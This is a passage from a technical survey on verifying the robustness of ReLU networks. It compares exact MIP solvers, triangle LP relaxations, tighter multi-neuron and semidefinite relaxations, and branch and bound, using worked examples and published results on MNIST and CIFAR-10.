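For the PGD-trained network at 0.1, the exact verifier left 18% of the test images undecided. The adversarial error is therefore between 16.25%, if the network is robust on all of them, and 34.37%, if it is robust on none. The relaxation overstates the error by 45 points in the first case and 27 in the second.

The attack found adversarial examples for 15.86% of the images, close to the lower end of the range, but this doesn't settle the question. The undecided images are the hardest for the solver, so the results on the others may not apply to them. On the normally trained network at 0.05, the attack and the exact verifier both found errors on 53.37% of the images, and the solver couldn't decide another 41%.

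The solver finished every image on the dual-trained networks, so their exact errors are known. The attack found all but 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points of that error. If attacks were equally effective on the other networks, their true errors would be near the lower ends of their ranges, but the experiment can't confirm this.

### The largest change each method can certify

The second experiment measured the minimum adversarial distortion, which is the half-width of the largest box around an image that contains no adversarial example. Widening the box until a verifier's proof fails gives a lower bound on this distance, and an attack gives an upper bound.

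On the small network, take the inputs to be a box of half-width r around the origin. All the pre-activations scale with r, so the exact minimum is c − r and the LP bound is c − 2r. The backward pass with parallel lines gives c − 2.5r. The property holds for every r below c, but the LP certifies it only below c/2 and the backward pass only below 0.4c, even though no intermediate bound is loose.

Salman and colleagues found gaps of similar size on trained networks. On MNIST, they report that the attack's upper bound is 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bound for networks trained normally or on PGD attacks, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on the dual bound. Going by the medians in their tables, these ranges fit the full LP, but the greedy dual's gap exceeds a factor of six on two networks. On CIFAR-10, they report factors between 1.5 and 2, though the full LP's medians are slightly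 more spread out, from about 1.3 to 2.1.

The second experiment has no exact results, so any weakness in the attack widens these gaps. The sample is also small, with ten images per dataset, because the full LP takes so long to solve.

The search for the certified radius was also coarse. For the two LP methods, it stopped once it had located the radius to within 5% of the greedy value. In several rows, the mean for the last-layer LP is exactly 1.05 times the greedy mean, a difference of one search step. The experiment therefore can't measure small differences between the verifiers precisely, although all three differ from the attack by much more.

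### Depth, width and radius

The next table gives the median gap between the full LP and the attack on MNIST, as a percentage of the attack's value. A gap of 50% means that the LP certifies half the distance at which the attack succeeds. A dash marks a value that Salman and colleagues don't give.

| Network | Normal | PGD attacks | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 100 | 46% | 33% | 21% |
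| 9 hidden layers of 100 | 57% | 64% | 26% |
| 9 hidden layers of 500 | 63% | 79% | – |
| Convolutional, width 1 | 53% | 38% | 31% |
| Convolutional, width 4 | 63% | 55% | 29% |
| Convolutional, width 8 | 69% | 56% | – |

The gap grows with depth in all three columns, most for PGD training, where it nearly doubles between two and nine hidden layers. It also grows with width for the first two kinds of training. Training doesn't seem to be needed for this effect, since the gap also rises in convolutional networks with random weights, from 62% at width 1 to 75% at width 4.

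Depth also changes the source of the optimisation loss. On the normally trained network with nine layers of 500 neurons, solving only the last LP exactly increases the certified radius by 5%. Solving the LPs for the intermediate bounds exactly as well increases it by another 27%. On the PGD-trained network with two layers of 100, solving these intermediate LPs adds no increase that the search could detect. One would expect this difference if errors in early intermediate bounds widen the later ones.

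A larger radius can affect the gap by widening the intervals, which makes more neurons unstable and enlarges the triangles of those already unstable. We can compare radii on a single network only for the normally trained one, because Salman and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius in the other rows. When the pixel change rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the relaxation's share of the gap grows from 13–16 points to 17–45 points. The ranges don't overlap, so the share does grow, but because of the time limit we can't tell exactly how much.

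### Why training on a bound narrows the gap

Training on a dual bound can raise that bound by raising the true minimum or by tightening the relaxation. An unstable neuron whose output has a negative coefficient h lowers the backward pass's bound by |h| times u|l|/(u − l), the largest vertical error of its triangle relaxation. Training can therefore raise the bound by reducing |h| or by shrinking the triangle.

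Changing a neuron's bias moves both limits of its interval by the same amount. With the interval [−0.5, 1.5], the error is 0.375. Raising the bias by 0.1 reduces the error to 0.32, and raising it by 0.5 makes the neuron stable, so the error disappears. For a given width, the error is largest when the interval is centred on zero, and it falls faster as the centre moves further from zero. Unless something else in the loss opposes the change, training tends to push a neuron that is already mostly on or mostly off into a fixed phase.

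This fits the counts of Tjeng and colleagues, who found far fewer unstable neurons in a network trained on a dual bound than in a PGD-trained one with the same architecture. It also helps explain why the exact verifier finished on the dual-trained networks. Salman and colleagues, however, measured longer times for the full LP on robustly trained networks, possibly because their program didn't simplify stable neurons.

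*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* targets the triangles directly by adding penalties to the training loss for wide intermediate bounds, unstable neurons, and the LP's error at each training input. On the small network, for example, the true margin at the input (0, 0) is c, but the LP allows c − 2, an error of 2. The paper reports that these penalties cut MIP solve times by up to a factor of 10,000 with competitive accuracy. Its networks approximate functions over a whole box and have no class margins, so the result doesn't directly apply to image classifiers.

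If training penalises the width of the bounds, it could, in principle, narrow the intervals by rescaling the weights, as Plate and colleagues did. The LP penalty avoids this weakness because such rescaling leaves the triangle LP's minimum unchanged.

Training on one kind of bound may not tighten another. Salman and colleagues also tested a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, which they describe as PGD-trained. Its source and test error of 4.18% suggest it is the network Tjeng and colleagues list as trained on a semidefinite bound. If so, training on the semidefinite bound didn't make the triangle LP tight. At a pixel change of 0.1, the full LP gives an upper bound of 60.14% on the error, while the exact error lies between 14.36% and 30.81%.

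The benefit is also less clear on CIFAR-10, where the dual-trained network had the smallest median gap on only one of the four architectures tested. With ten images per network, this could be chance, but the clear pattern on MNIST may not hold in general.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust training can raise the error on unchanged images, especially when it allows for larger pixel changes. On the network with two layers of 100 neurons, normal training gives a test error of 2.05%. PGD training lowers it to 1.53% for pixel changes of 0.03 and 1.62% for 0.05, but raises it to 3.33% for 0.1.

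| Pixel change in training | Error on unchanged images | Exact adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% |
| 0.2 | 15.72% | 36.33% |
| 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% |
| 0.4 | 67.97% | 83.17% |

At 0.1, the error on unchanged images is less than a percentage point higher than with PGD training, and the adversarial error is at least 1.8 points lower. The greedy dual can also certify 82% of the test images instead of 29%. At 0.4, the network misclassifies two thirds of the unchanged digits, so a tight bound on its adversarial error has little practical value.

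A tight bound is not evidence that a network classifies well. For example, a network whose weights are all zero has no relaxation gap, but it gives every image the same scores.

The fully connected network's architecture accounts for part of its error on unchanged images. Tjeng and colleagues measured an exact adversarial error of 48.98% for a convolutional network trained on a dual bound at 0.4. That network's error on unchanged images can't exceed its adversarial error, so it is at least 19 points lower than the fully connected network's.

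### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later measurements also show wide gaps on networks not trained to be easy to verify. However, the recent papers discussed here don't compare exact, LP and greedy bounds on the same networks, so we can't use them to update the estimate of how much each of the two losses contributes to the gap.

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) compares an attack with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines fast bound propagation with branch and bound. The table gives the share of images that each network classifies correctly, the share the attack couldn't break, and the share α,β-CROWN verified within 2,000 seconds.

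| Network | ReLUs | Pixel change | Correct | Unbroken | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 0.026 | 99% | 90% | 40% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100 | 800 | 0.026 | 97% | 86% | 28% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 0.035 | 100% | 94% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 16,634 | 2/255 | 78% | 62% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 8/255 | 29% | 25% | 25% |

The verifier starts from a relaxed bound and improves it by branching, so the starting bound alone can't verify more images than the whole search. On the first network, the gap between the starting bound and the attack is therefore at least 50 percentage points. Solving the full MIP with a 10,000-second limit also verified only 40% of the images.

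The same paper gives evidence that loose bounds, rather than weak attacks, cause most of the gap on its MNIST networks. On each of the six hard networks, its partial MIP, run after a short attempt with α,β-CROWN, left 8% to 15% of the images undecided, compared with 20% to 58% for α,β-CROWN alone with its 2,000-second limit. A partial MIP can only prove robustness, not refute it, so the images it settled were robust. On the first network, they make up at least 35% of the images. This makes it more plausible that the true errors in Salman and colleagues' experiment are also near the lower ends of their ranges, although the networks and pixel changes differ.

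The effect of training also appears in a much larger network, a residual network trained on a dual bound. The verifier settled every image in about two seconds, but the network classifies only 29% of the images correctly.

In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) compared exact minima from a MIP solver with bounds from the standard semidefinite relaxation. For each architecture, they tested 100 networks with two inputs and random weights. The semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks became wider or deeper, as the LP bounds did in 2019. The paper doesn't measure an LP bound, and the semidefinite results can't replace one because, as Salman and colleagues note, the semidefinite relaxation is tighter than the triangle LP on some networks and looser on others, such as those with one neuron per layer.

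The benefit of solving LPs for individual neurons depends on the problem. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) tests a verifier for networks that take graphs as input. The verifier normally solves LPs for every unstable ReLU but can use interval bounds for a chosen fraction of them. On one benchmark, at a perturbation of 0.01, it verified nine graphs with LPs alone. With interval bounds for 90% of the unstable neurons, it verified six and ran 8.7 times faster. On a power-grid benchmark, interval bounds verified as many graphs as the LPs and were two to nine times faster.

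## Relaxations tighter than the triangle

On networks not trained for easy verification, the triangles cause most of the gap, so better multipliers can't close it. The convex relaxation barrier applies to methods that relax each ReLU separately over its pre-activation interval. A tighter relaxation has to use information the interval leaves out, such as the neuron's individual inputs, the values of other neurons in its layer, or products of those values.

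### Relaxing a neuron over all its inputs

The triangle for a₁ depends on the inputs only through their sum, z₁ = x₁ + x₂. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) instead takes the convex hull of all points (x, a) where a = max(0, w·x + b) and each input lies between its own lower and upper limits. For a neuron in a later layer, the inputs x are the previous layer's outputs.

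For the first two neurons of the small network, this hull has the upper limits

a₁ ≤ min(1 + x₁, 1 + x₂) and a₂ ≤ min(1 + x₁, 1 − x₂).

The upper side of the triangle for a₁, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, is the average of 1 + x₁ and 1 + x₂, so the new limit is never higher.

Suppose first that the margin is c − a₁ − a₂, without the third neuron. Its exact minimum is c − 2, and the triangle LP gives c − 3. Summing the inequalities a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2, so the new relaxation gives the exact minimum.

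When the margin includes a₃ again, the bound stays at c − 2, while the exact minimum is c − 1. At x₁ = x₂ = 0 all the new limits equal 1, so the LP still allows a₁ = a₂ = 1 and a₃ = 0. The value a₁ = 1 is the average of that neuron's real outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a₂ = 1 is the average at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each neuron can reach its average separately, but no single mixture of inputs produces both.

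The improvement for one neuron can be arbitrarily large. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a neuron that adds an even number n of inputs, each between −1 and 1. At the input (1, −1, 1, −1, …), where the sum is zero, the triangle allows an output of n/2, while the hull over the inputs allows only zero.

### Exponentially many inequalities

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) give a formula for the whole hull in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. Each input's low end is the limit that makes z smaller, and its high end is the other limit. Let tᵢ be the fraction of the way input i has moved from its low end to its high end, and let rᵢ be how much z rises when input i moves the full distance.

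For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their low ends and all others are at their high ends. The hull then has one upper inequality for every set I and further input h such that ℓ(I) ≥ 0 but adding h to I makes it negative:

a ≤ Σ rᵢtᵢ + ℓ(I) tₕ, where the sum runs over the inputs in I.

For a₁, taking I = {x₁} and h = x₂ gives ℓ(I) = −1 + 1 = 0 and the inequality a₁ ≤ 1 + x₁. Swapping x₁ and x₂ gives a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂.

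The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A neuron with two inputs has two inequalities, one with ten inputs can have 1,260, and one with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10³⁰. However, a verifier can quickly find the tightest one at any point. It sorts the inputs by tᵢ, smallest first, and adds them to I until the next input, h, would make ℓ(I) negative. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a version that avoids the full sort and takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

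This works because the hull's upper limit at x is the highest average output among mixtures of the box's corners that average to x. Since the ReLU is convex, that average is highest when the inputs are at their high ends together. One such mixture picks a random threshold between 0 and 1, then sets every input with tᵢ above it to its high end and the rest to their low ends. Its average output equals the right-hand side of the inequality that sorting produces.

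A verifier can therefore solve the triangle LP, add the most violated inequality for each neuron, and solve again. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call this method OptC2V and run three rounds for every bound. In theory, the ellipsoid algorithm solves the complete relaxation in polynomial time, although their experiments use the simplex method.

Their other method, FastC2V, keeps the single backward pass. It first runs a pass with the usual lines and then reconstructs every neuron's value at its solution. If a neuron's value violates one of the new inequalities, that inequality becomes the neuron's upper line for the next pass. For the margin c − a₁ − a₂, the first pass gives c − 3 at x₁ = 1. Any x₂ attains this minimum, so we can take x₂ = 0, where the upper lines give a₁ = a₂ = 1.5. Both values exceed the new limit of 1, so the method switches to the lines 1 + x₂ and 1 − x₂, and the next pass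 gives c − 2.

The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified, with the average time per image. The triangle LP method solves LPs for the intermediate bounds as well, so its result is the best that the barrier allows. The last column gives the number of images for which an attack found no adversarial example.

| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | Unbroken |
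|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6×100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (9 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, 9×200 | 259 (6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 162 (0.9 s) | 274 (5 s) | 242 (23 s) | 436 (55 s) | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 (7 s) | 691 (16 s) | 743 (25 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 (3 s) | 390 (15 s) | 373 (38 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |

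FastC2V verifies more images than the triangle LP on every network except the large convolutional one, which had been trained for provable robustness. One well-chosen upper line can therefore be more effective than solving the looser problem exactly. OptC2V verifies the most images on every network. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues report that it takes 1.2 to 2.7 times as long as the LP, but their timings for the large convolutional network give a factor of four. On the fully connected networks, even OptC2V verifies far fewer images than withstand the attack.

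### Fewer inequalities or more variables

The hull over the inputs also has a short description if each neuron gets its own copy of every input, split into one part for the "on" phase and one for the "off" phase. But a layer of 500 neurons fed by another 500 would need 250,000 extra variables.

Partition-based formulations give up some of the full hull's tightness to use fewer inequalities. They divide a neuron's inputs into a few groups and treat the weighted sum of each group as a single input. Over a box, the group sums vary independently, so the same hull formula applies to them. One group gives the triangle, and one group per input gives the full hull. With four groups, there are at most 12 upper inequalities, however many inputs the neuron has. The small network's neurons have only two inputs each, so the only possible partitions give the triangle or the full hull.

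### Sparse dual solvers

The extra inequalities make the LP even slower for a general solver. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, therefore solve the tighter relaxation through its Lagrangian dual. They keep the variable δ of the mixed-integer encoding and let it range between 0 and 1. Let Lᵢ and Uᵢ be the low and high ends of input i. Every subset I of the inputs, which they call a mask, gives the inequality

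a ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − δ)) + δ(b + Σ wᵢUᵢ),

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over all the others.

The mask with every input gives a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), and the empty mask gives a ≤ uδ, with l and u from interval arithmetic. These are the two upper inequalities of the original encoding, and the tighter relaxation adds the inequalities from all the other masks. For a₁, the mask {x₂} gives a₁ ≤ x₂ + (1 − δ) + δ = 1 + x₂. Finding the mask whose inequality is most violated takes one comparison per input, because an input belongs to that mask exactly when tᵢ ≤ δ.

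The dual has one multiplier per mask, so the number of multipliers is exponential. But a solver can leave most of them at zero, which takes no memory and keeps the bound valid. The solver Active Set starts with only the two original masks. As it runs supergradient ascent, it regularly finds the mask whose inequality is most violated at the current minimising values and adds that mask to the set. In the example without a₃, two of the new inequalities were enough for the exact answer.

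Active Set needs more memory as its active set grows. A second solver, Saddle Point, keeps memory proportional to the number of neurons by taking steps like those of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, but it may restrict the multipliers and so lose some tightness. Both run on GPUs and, according to De Palma and colleagues, give better bounds than standard LP solvers in about a tenth of the time.

They also warn against dropping the limits l and u on the pre-activations. The hull over the inputs uses only the previous layer's limits, whereas l and u may come from a more precise method. A relaxation that ignores l and u can be looser than the triangle, so their solvers use both sets of limits.

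### Several neurons at once

Relaxing each neuron over its inputs doesn't help the small network with a₃, because the missing inequality, a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, involves two neurons. The convex hull of the whole hidden layer includes this inequality, which is enough to raise the bound to the exact minimum, c − 1.

The convex hull of a whole layer is usually too large to compute. The k-ReLU method, published in 2019, instead works on groups of k neurons from one layer. The outputs are affine within each of a group's 2ᵏ phase patterns, and the method computes the convex hull of the union of these pieces. PRIMA, a verifier from 2022, approximates these hulls so it can handle more groups.

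Pairing the first two neurons is enough here, but only if the verifier uses more than their individual intervals. Bounds on z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ give the same diamond that ZonoDual uses for this pair. At the diamond's four corners, a₁ + a₂ equals (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1, which is x₁ + 1. Since a₁ + a₂ is convex and this function is linear, a₁ + a₂ is at most x₁ + 1 throughout the diamond.

As with ZonoDual, pairing the first neuron with the third does not tighten the bound. At the input (1, 1), the correct outputs a₁ = 2 and a₃ = 1 satisfy any valid joint constraint, and the triangle for the second neuron still allows a₂ = 1, which gives a margin of c − 2.

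Relaxing several neurons jointly doesn't always beat a better relaxation of each neuron. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compare OptC2V with published results for kPoly, a verifier that uses k-ReLU. OptC2V verified more images on five of seven networks. The largest difference was on the small convolutional MNIST network, where OptC2V verified 436 images and kPoly verified 347. kPoly verified more on the other two networks, by 12 images and by one. The two relaxations use different information, so a verifier could combine them.

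### Choosing a few neurons

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* avoids most of the computation by jointly relaxing only two or three neurons of one layer. To choose them, it adapts a rule that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split. For each candidate neuron, the rule estimates how wide the output bounds would remain after fixing the neuron's phase.

The method then writes inequalities that add or subtract the chosen neurons' outputs, with each output corrected by a multiple of that neuron's pre-activation. There are 4 sign patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. For each pattern, the method looks for the smallest constant that keeps the inequality valid. It can bound the expression separately in each combination of phases and keep the largest bound, which is sound because every run is in one of those combinations.

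In the small network, one of these expressions is (a₁ − z₁/2) + (a₂ − z₂/2). The two triangles alone bound it by 2. The table lists its bound in each phase combination.

| Phases of neurons 1 and 2 | Expression | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| on, on | (z₁ + z₂)/2 = x₁ | 1 |
| on, off | (z₁ − z₂)/2 = x₂ | 1 |
| off, on | (z₂ − z₁)/2 = −x₂ | 1 |
| off, off | −(z₁ + z₂)/2 = −x₁ | 1 |

The constant is therefore 1, and substituting z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.

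The paper adds this step to the verifier Marabou, before splitting starts, and tests it on 344 robustness queries with a limit of 235 minutes each. Marabou solved 202 queries with DeepPoly's bounds and 301 with joint constraints on a few neurons. With joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons, it solved only 94, because it spent too long generating them. On one network, however, Marabou solved all 36 queries with the larger set of constraints, compared with 29 with the smaller set and 10 with DeepPoly's bounds.

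The comparison doesn't measure k-ReLU or PRIMA, because the version with nearly all neurons is the paper's own stand-in for joint relaxation. It also includes no network that uses only ordinary ReLUs. Most of the queries concern leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small number instead of setting them to zero. The added preparation made Marabou slower on easy queries.

### Semidefinite relaxations

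The output of a ReLU is also the only value of a that satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a(a − z) = 0.

The equation a(a − z) = 0 holds only when a is 0 or z, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang built a relaxation on this form in 2018. They introduce a new variable for every product of two network values, which makes the equation linear, and arrange these variables in a matrix. When the network runs on an actual input, the matrix contains the products of one list of numbers with itself. The relaxation replaces this requirement with a weaker condition, that the matrix is positive semidefinite. This means that it assigns a non-negative value to the square of any linear combination of the listed quantities.

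The resulting problem is a semidefinite program (SDP). Its dual looks for a proof that writes a bound as a sum of terms that can't be negative. For the small network, one such proof is the identity

√2 (x₁ + √2 − a₁ − a₂) = (1 − x₁²)/2 + (1 − x₂²)/2 + (a₁ − z₁/2 − 1/√2)² + (a₂ − z₂/2 − 1/√2)².

It holds whenever the network runs, because a₁(a₁ − z₁) and a₂(a₂ − z₂) are then both zero. The right-hand side is never negative over the box, so a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + √2 and the margin is at least c − √2, or about c − 1.41.

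This is the best bound the SDP gives here, because its constraints require the ReLU equations to hold only on average. Suppose the four corners of the input box are equally likely, and set a₁ = z₁/2 + 0.71, a₂ = z₂/2 + 0.71 and a₃ = 0. At the corner (−1, −1), a₁ is then −0.29, which no ReLU can output. But the average of a₁(a₁ − z₁) over the four corners is zero, and the other averages also meet the constraints, so they are feasible for the SDP.

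The next table compares the relaxations on both versions of the margin.

| Relaxation | c − a₁ − a₂ | c − a₁ − a₂ + a₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | c − 3 | c − 2 |
| Each neuron over its inputs | c − 2 | c − 2 |
| Semidefinite | c − 2.41 | c − 1.41 |
| First two neurons jointly | c − 2 | c − 1 |
| Exact | c − 2 | c − 1 |

The SDP is tighter than the triangles in both columns, but it can be looser for a single neuron. With l = −0.1 and u = 2, the triangle allows an output of at most 0.095 at z = 0, while the SDP allows 0.22. Adding the triangle's upper side to the SDP as a constraint avoids this loss.

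### Adding non-negative products

In the SDP's solution for the small network, the average of a₁(a₃ − z₃) is −0.5. In a real run, both factors are non-negative, so their product is too. The doubly non-negative relaxation therefore requires the average product of every pair of non-negative quantities to be non-negative, including the distances of the inputs from their limits. On the small network, this raises the bound above c − 1.41.

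An exact version of this idea requires the matrix to be an average of outer products of non-negative vectors with themselves. This completely positive program is convex and has no relaxation gap, but it can still be as hard to solve as exact verification, because even testing whether a matrix meets the condition is NP-hard.

In *(DNN)²*, Zhang and colleagues report that their solver for the doubly non-negative relaxation matched the exact minimum in 95% of cases on networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons, one output and random weights. Ten neurons have at most 1,024 phase patterns, so a MIP solver easily finds the exact answer for such networks. The paper also reports that the relaxation was exact in all but two instances of wider and deeper random networks, but it leaves open whether this holds for larger, trained networks.

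The relaxation takes a lot of computation because its number of variables grows with the square of the number of neurons. Standard SDP methods also take time that grows roughly with the cube of the matrix size. In a timing test, the standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons, even though the input region was a single point.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the size by writing the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. This makes the problem non-convex, so the solver may stop at a local minimum. The value there can lie above the true minimum margin, so a verifier that used it as a lower bound would be unsound. The solver reached the relaxation's global minimum in 84% to 100% of queries, depending on the architecture.

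To confirm that a solution is globally optimal, they search for multipliers that make a certain matrix positive semidefinite. The usual tests fail because the many non-negativity constraints leave the multipliers undetermined. The search is itself an SDP as large as the relaxation, so proving a bound still requires the computation that the factorisation was meant to avoid. They note that the search can stop at the first valid certificate and leave a faster version to future work.

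### Sums of squares of higher degree

The proof for the small network used squares of linear expressions. Allowing squares of higher-degree polynomials gives a sequence of tighter relaxations. In the relaxation of order ω, every term in the proof has degree at most 2ω. Under mild conditions, the bounds converge to the exact answer as ω grows, but the SDP also grows rapidly.

In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) prove that order 2 is exact for networks with one hidden layer in which each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other unstable neuron. The problem then splits into separate blocks of one or two unstable neurons.

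The theorem requires both neurons in each pair to depend on their shared inputs through a single number. Whatever the shared inputs are, each neuron's private inputs alone must also be able to make it either active or inactive. The theorem has a further condition on the objective.

The small network doesn't qualify, since all three neurons share x₁. The first two neurons alone don't qualify either, because they have no private inputs and depend on their shared inputs through both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. In an ordinary fully connected layer, every neuron shares every input, so the theorem applies only to very sparse networks.

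### Keeping the shape of the input region

A full SDP is too large for most image classifiers, but a backward pass can achieve part of its precision. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for ℓ₂ balls, which are input regions that limit the Euclidean length of the change to the whole image. Interval methods enclose the pre-activations in a box. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

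An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, also encloses the pre-activations in an axis-aligned ellipsoid. But multiplying by a weight matrix usually rotates and flattens an ellipsoid, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid that contains the result may be much larger. The new method instead uses the exact set of points Wx + b with x in the previous ellipsoid. It also optimises the slopes of the linear bounds freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN.

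If the inputs of the small network range over the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, the exact minimum is still c − 1, and the three pre-activations form a flat disc in three dimensions. The formula that SDP-CROWN uses encloses this disc in an ellipsoid with half-axes 2, 2 and 1.41. The ellipsoid and the intervals together still allow the points (1.41, 1.41, 0) and (−1.41, −1.41, 0), which no input produces. Any linear bound that holds at both points gives at most c − 1.41. The new method keeps the flat disc, which excludes these points, and its formula gives exactly c − 1.

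Using the exact set would require solving a large SDP at every optimisation step. Chiu and colleagues replace its matrix condition with a stricter, sufficient one that compares each diagonal entry with a weighted sum of the other entries in its row. The bound therefore remains valid, and a GPU can evaluate the new condition quickly for convolutional layers. In the experiments on networks without special regularisation, they apply the new constraint only to the first layer.

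The table shows the share of images that each method verified on three of these networks. The last column gives the results for the new method with branching.

| Network and radius | Attack's limit | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method | With branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.15 | 98% | 3% | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
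| CIFAR-10, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |

Without branching, the new method took 4 to 25 seconds per image on these networks, compared with 2 to 3 for α-CROWN. On networks trained so that their output changes only slowly, the improvement over SDP-CROWN was smaller, at 2 to 11.5 percentage points. The experiments don't cover box-shaped input sets, where interval methods lose less precision, so the results can't be compared with those for pixel-wise changes.

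### A function that triangles never analyse exactly

Building a network so that the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds is not always an alternative to tightening the relaxation. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has a precise triangle analysis, meaning one whose bounds equal the true range of the output on every box.

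The obvious network for max(x, y) is y + ReLU(x − y). On the box [0, 1] × [0, 1] its true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation allows ReLU(x − y) to be as large as (x − y + 1)/2, which gives an upper bound of 1.5, reached at (1, 1). This failure is surprising because the function never decreases in either input, so its maximum over a box is its value at the upper corner.

A local argument shows why a better-designed network can't help. A finite network has finitely many lines along which some neuron changes slope, so some point (p, p) on the diagonal x = y has a small box of half-width r around it in which neurons change slope only on the diagonal.

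If a neuron's pre-activation is zero at (p, p), it can't change sign within either side of the diagonal, since that would create another line. So on each side, the pre-activation is a multiple of d = x − y. All other neurons are stable if r is small enough. The LP's constraints on the neurons that may be unstable therefore involve the inputs only through d, which ranges from −2r to 2r.

The output can be written as (x + y)/2 + |d|/2. At the upper corner, (p + r, p + r), the difference d is zero and the correct output is p + r. But the LP also allows the unstable neurons to take the average of their values at d = 2r and d = −2r. In that average, |d|/2 contributes r instead of zero, so the LP allows an output of p + 2r. These values of d occur only at the corners (p + r, p − r) and (p − r, p + r), where x + y is smaller, but the LP does not account for this.

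Relaxing the neuron over both inputs removes the error for y + ReLU(x − y), because the network has only one ReLU. The theorem also doesn't rule out close approximations. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for any continuous function and any tolerance, some network approximates the function and has bounds that even interval arithmetic can compute to within that tolerance. For every convex piecewise linear function of one input, the triangle relaxation is exact on some network that computes the function.

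### When the hull of every layer isn't enough

Relaxing whole layers jointly gives exact answers for one hidden layer, but not for every deeper network. Take one input x in [−1, 1] and compute

a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(−x), then b = ReLU(a₁ − a₂),

with the margin c − a₁ + b. Since a₁ − a₂ = x, the second layer recomputes a₁, and the margin is c for every input.

The hull of the first layer contains the average of the runs at x = 1 and x = −1, which has x = 0 and a₁ = a₂ = 1/2. The relaxation of the second layer must allow this point as an input, and b = ReLU(0) = 0 there. The average of b over the two runs is 1/2, but no constraint links b to those runs. The bound is therefore at most c − 1/2, no better than the triangles give.

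Taking hulls over k consecutive layers at a time doesn't solve the problem, because one can separate the two steps with k layers that only copy a₁ and a₂. No group of k layers then contains both steps.

Rewriting the network can restore exactness. If the first layer computes b as ReLU(x), its hull contains the equation b = a₁ and the bound is c. Every ReLU network has a similar rewriting for lower bounds. By a standard theorem, the network's margin is a minimum of maxima of affine functions. The new network passes the input forward, computes each maximum one affine function at a time, and then takes the minimum.

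At any input the relaxation allows, the relaxed value of each maximum is at least its true value. This still holds when the relaxation averages points, because the maxima are convex. So no relaxed value is below the true minimum margin E, and neither is the minimum of these values. The last steps, which compute that minimum, need joint hulls because the triangle relaxation can't compute even the minimum of two numbers exactly.

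The rewritten network may be exponentially larger than the original, because the number of affine functions can grow that fast. The hull of each layer also remains hard to compute.

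## Branch and bound: from loose bounds to exact answers

Branch and bound divides the problem into cases that are easier to bound, whereas tighter relaxations improve the bound on the whole problem at once. Given enough time, branch and bound turns a loose lower bound into a definite answer.

### Splitting a neuron into its two phases

A branch-and-bound verifier searches much like a MIP solver, but it splits neurons directly and can bound each case with any method. If a case's lower bound isn't positive, the verifier runs the real network on a promising input, such as the one where the relaxation reached its minimum. A margin of zero or less there disproves the property and ends the search. Otherwise, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the case in two, with z ≥ 0 and a = z in one and z ≤ 0 and a = 0 in the other. The property is true if no open cases remain.

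In the small network with c = 1.7, the triangle LP gives c − 2 = −0.3, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits the third neuron and keeps the old intervals for the other two. In the "on" case, a₃ = x₁ and the other outputs add up to at most x₁ + 2, so the bound is c − 2. In the "off" case, a₃ = 0 and the margin is at least c − 2 − x₁, which is lowest at x₁ = 0, so the bound is again c − 2. The split doesn't improve the bound because a₃ already had its true value in the LP solution.

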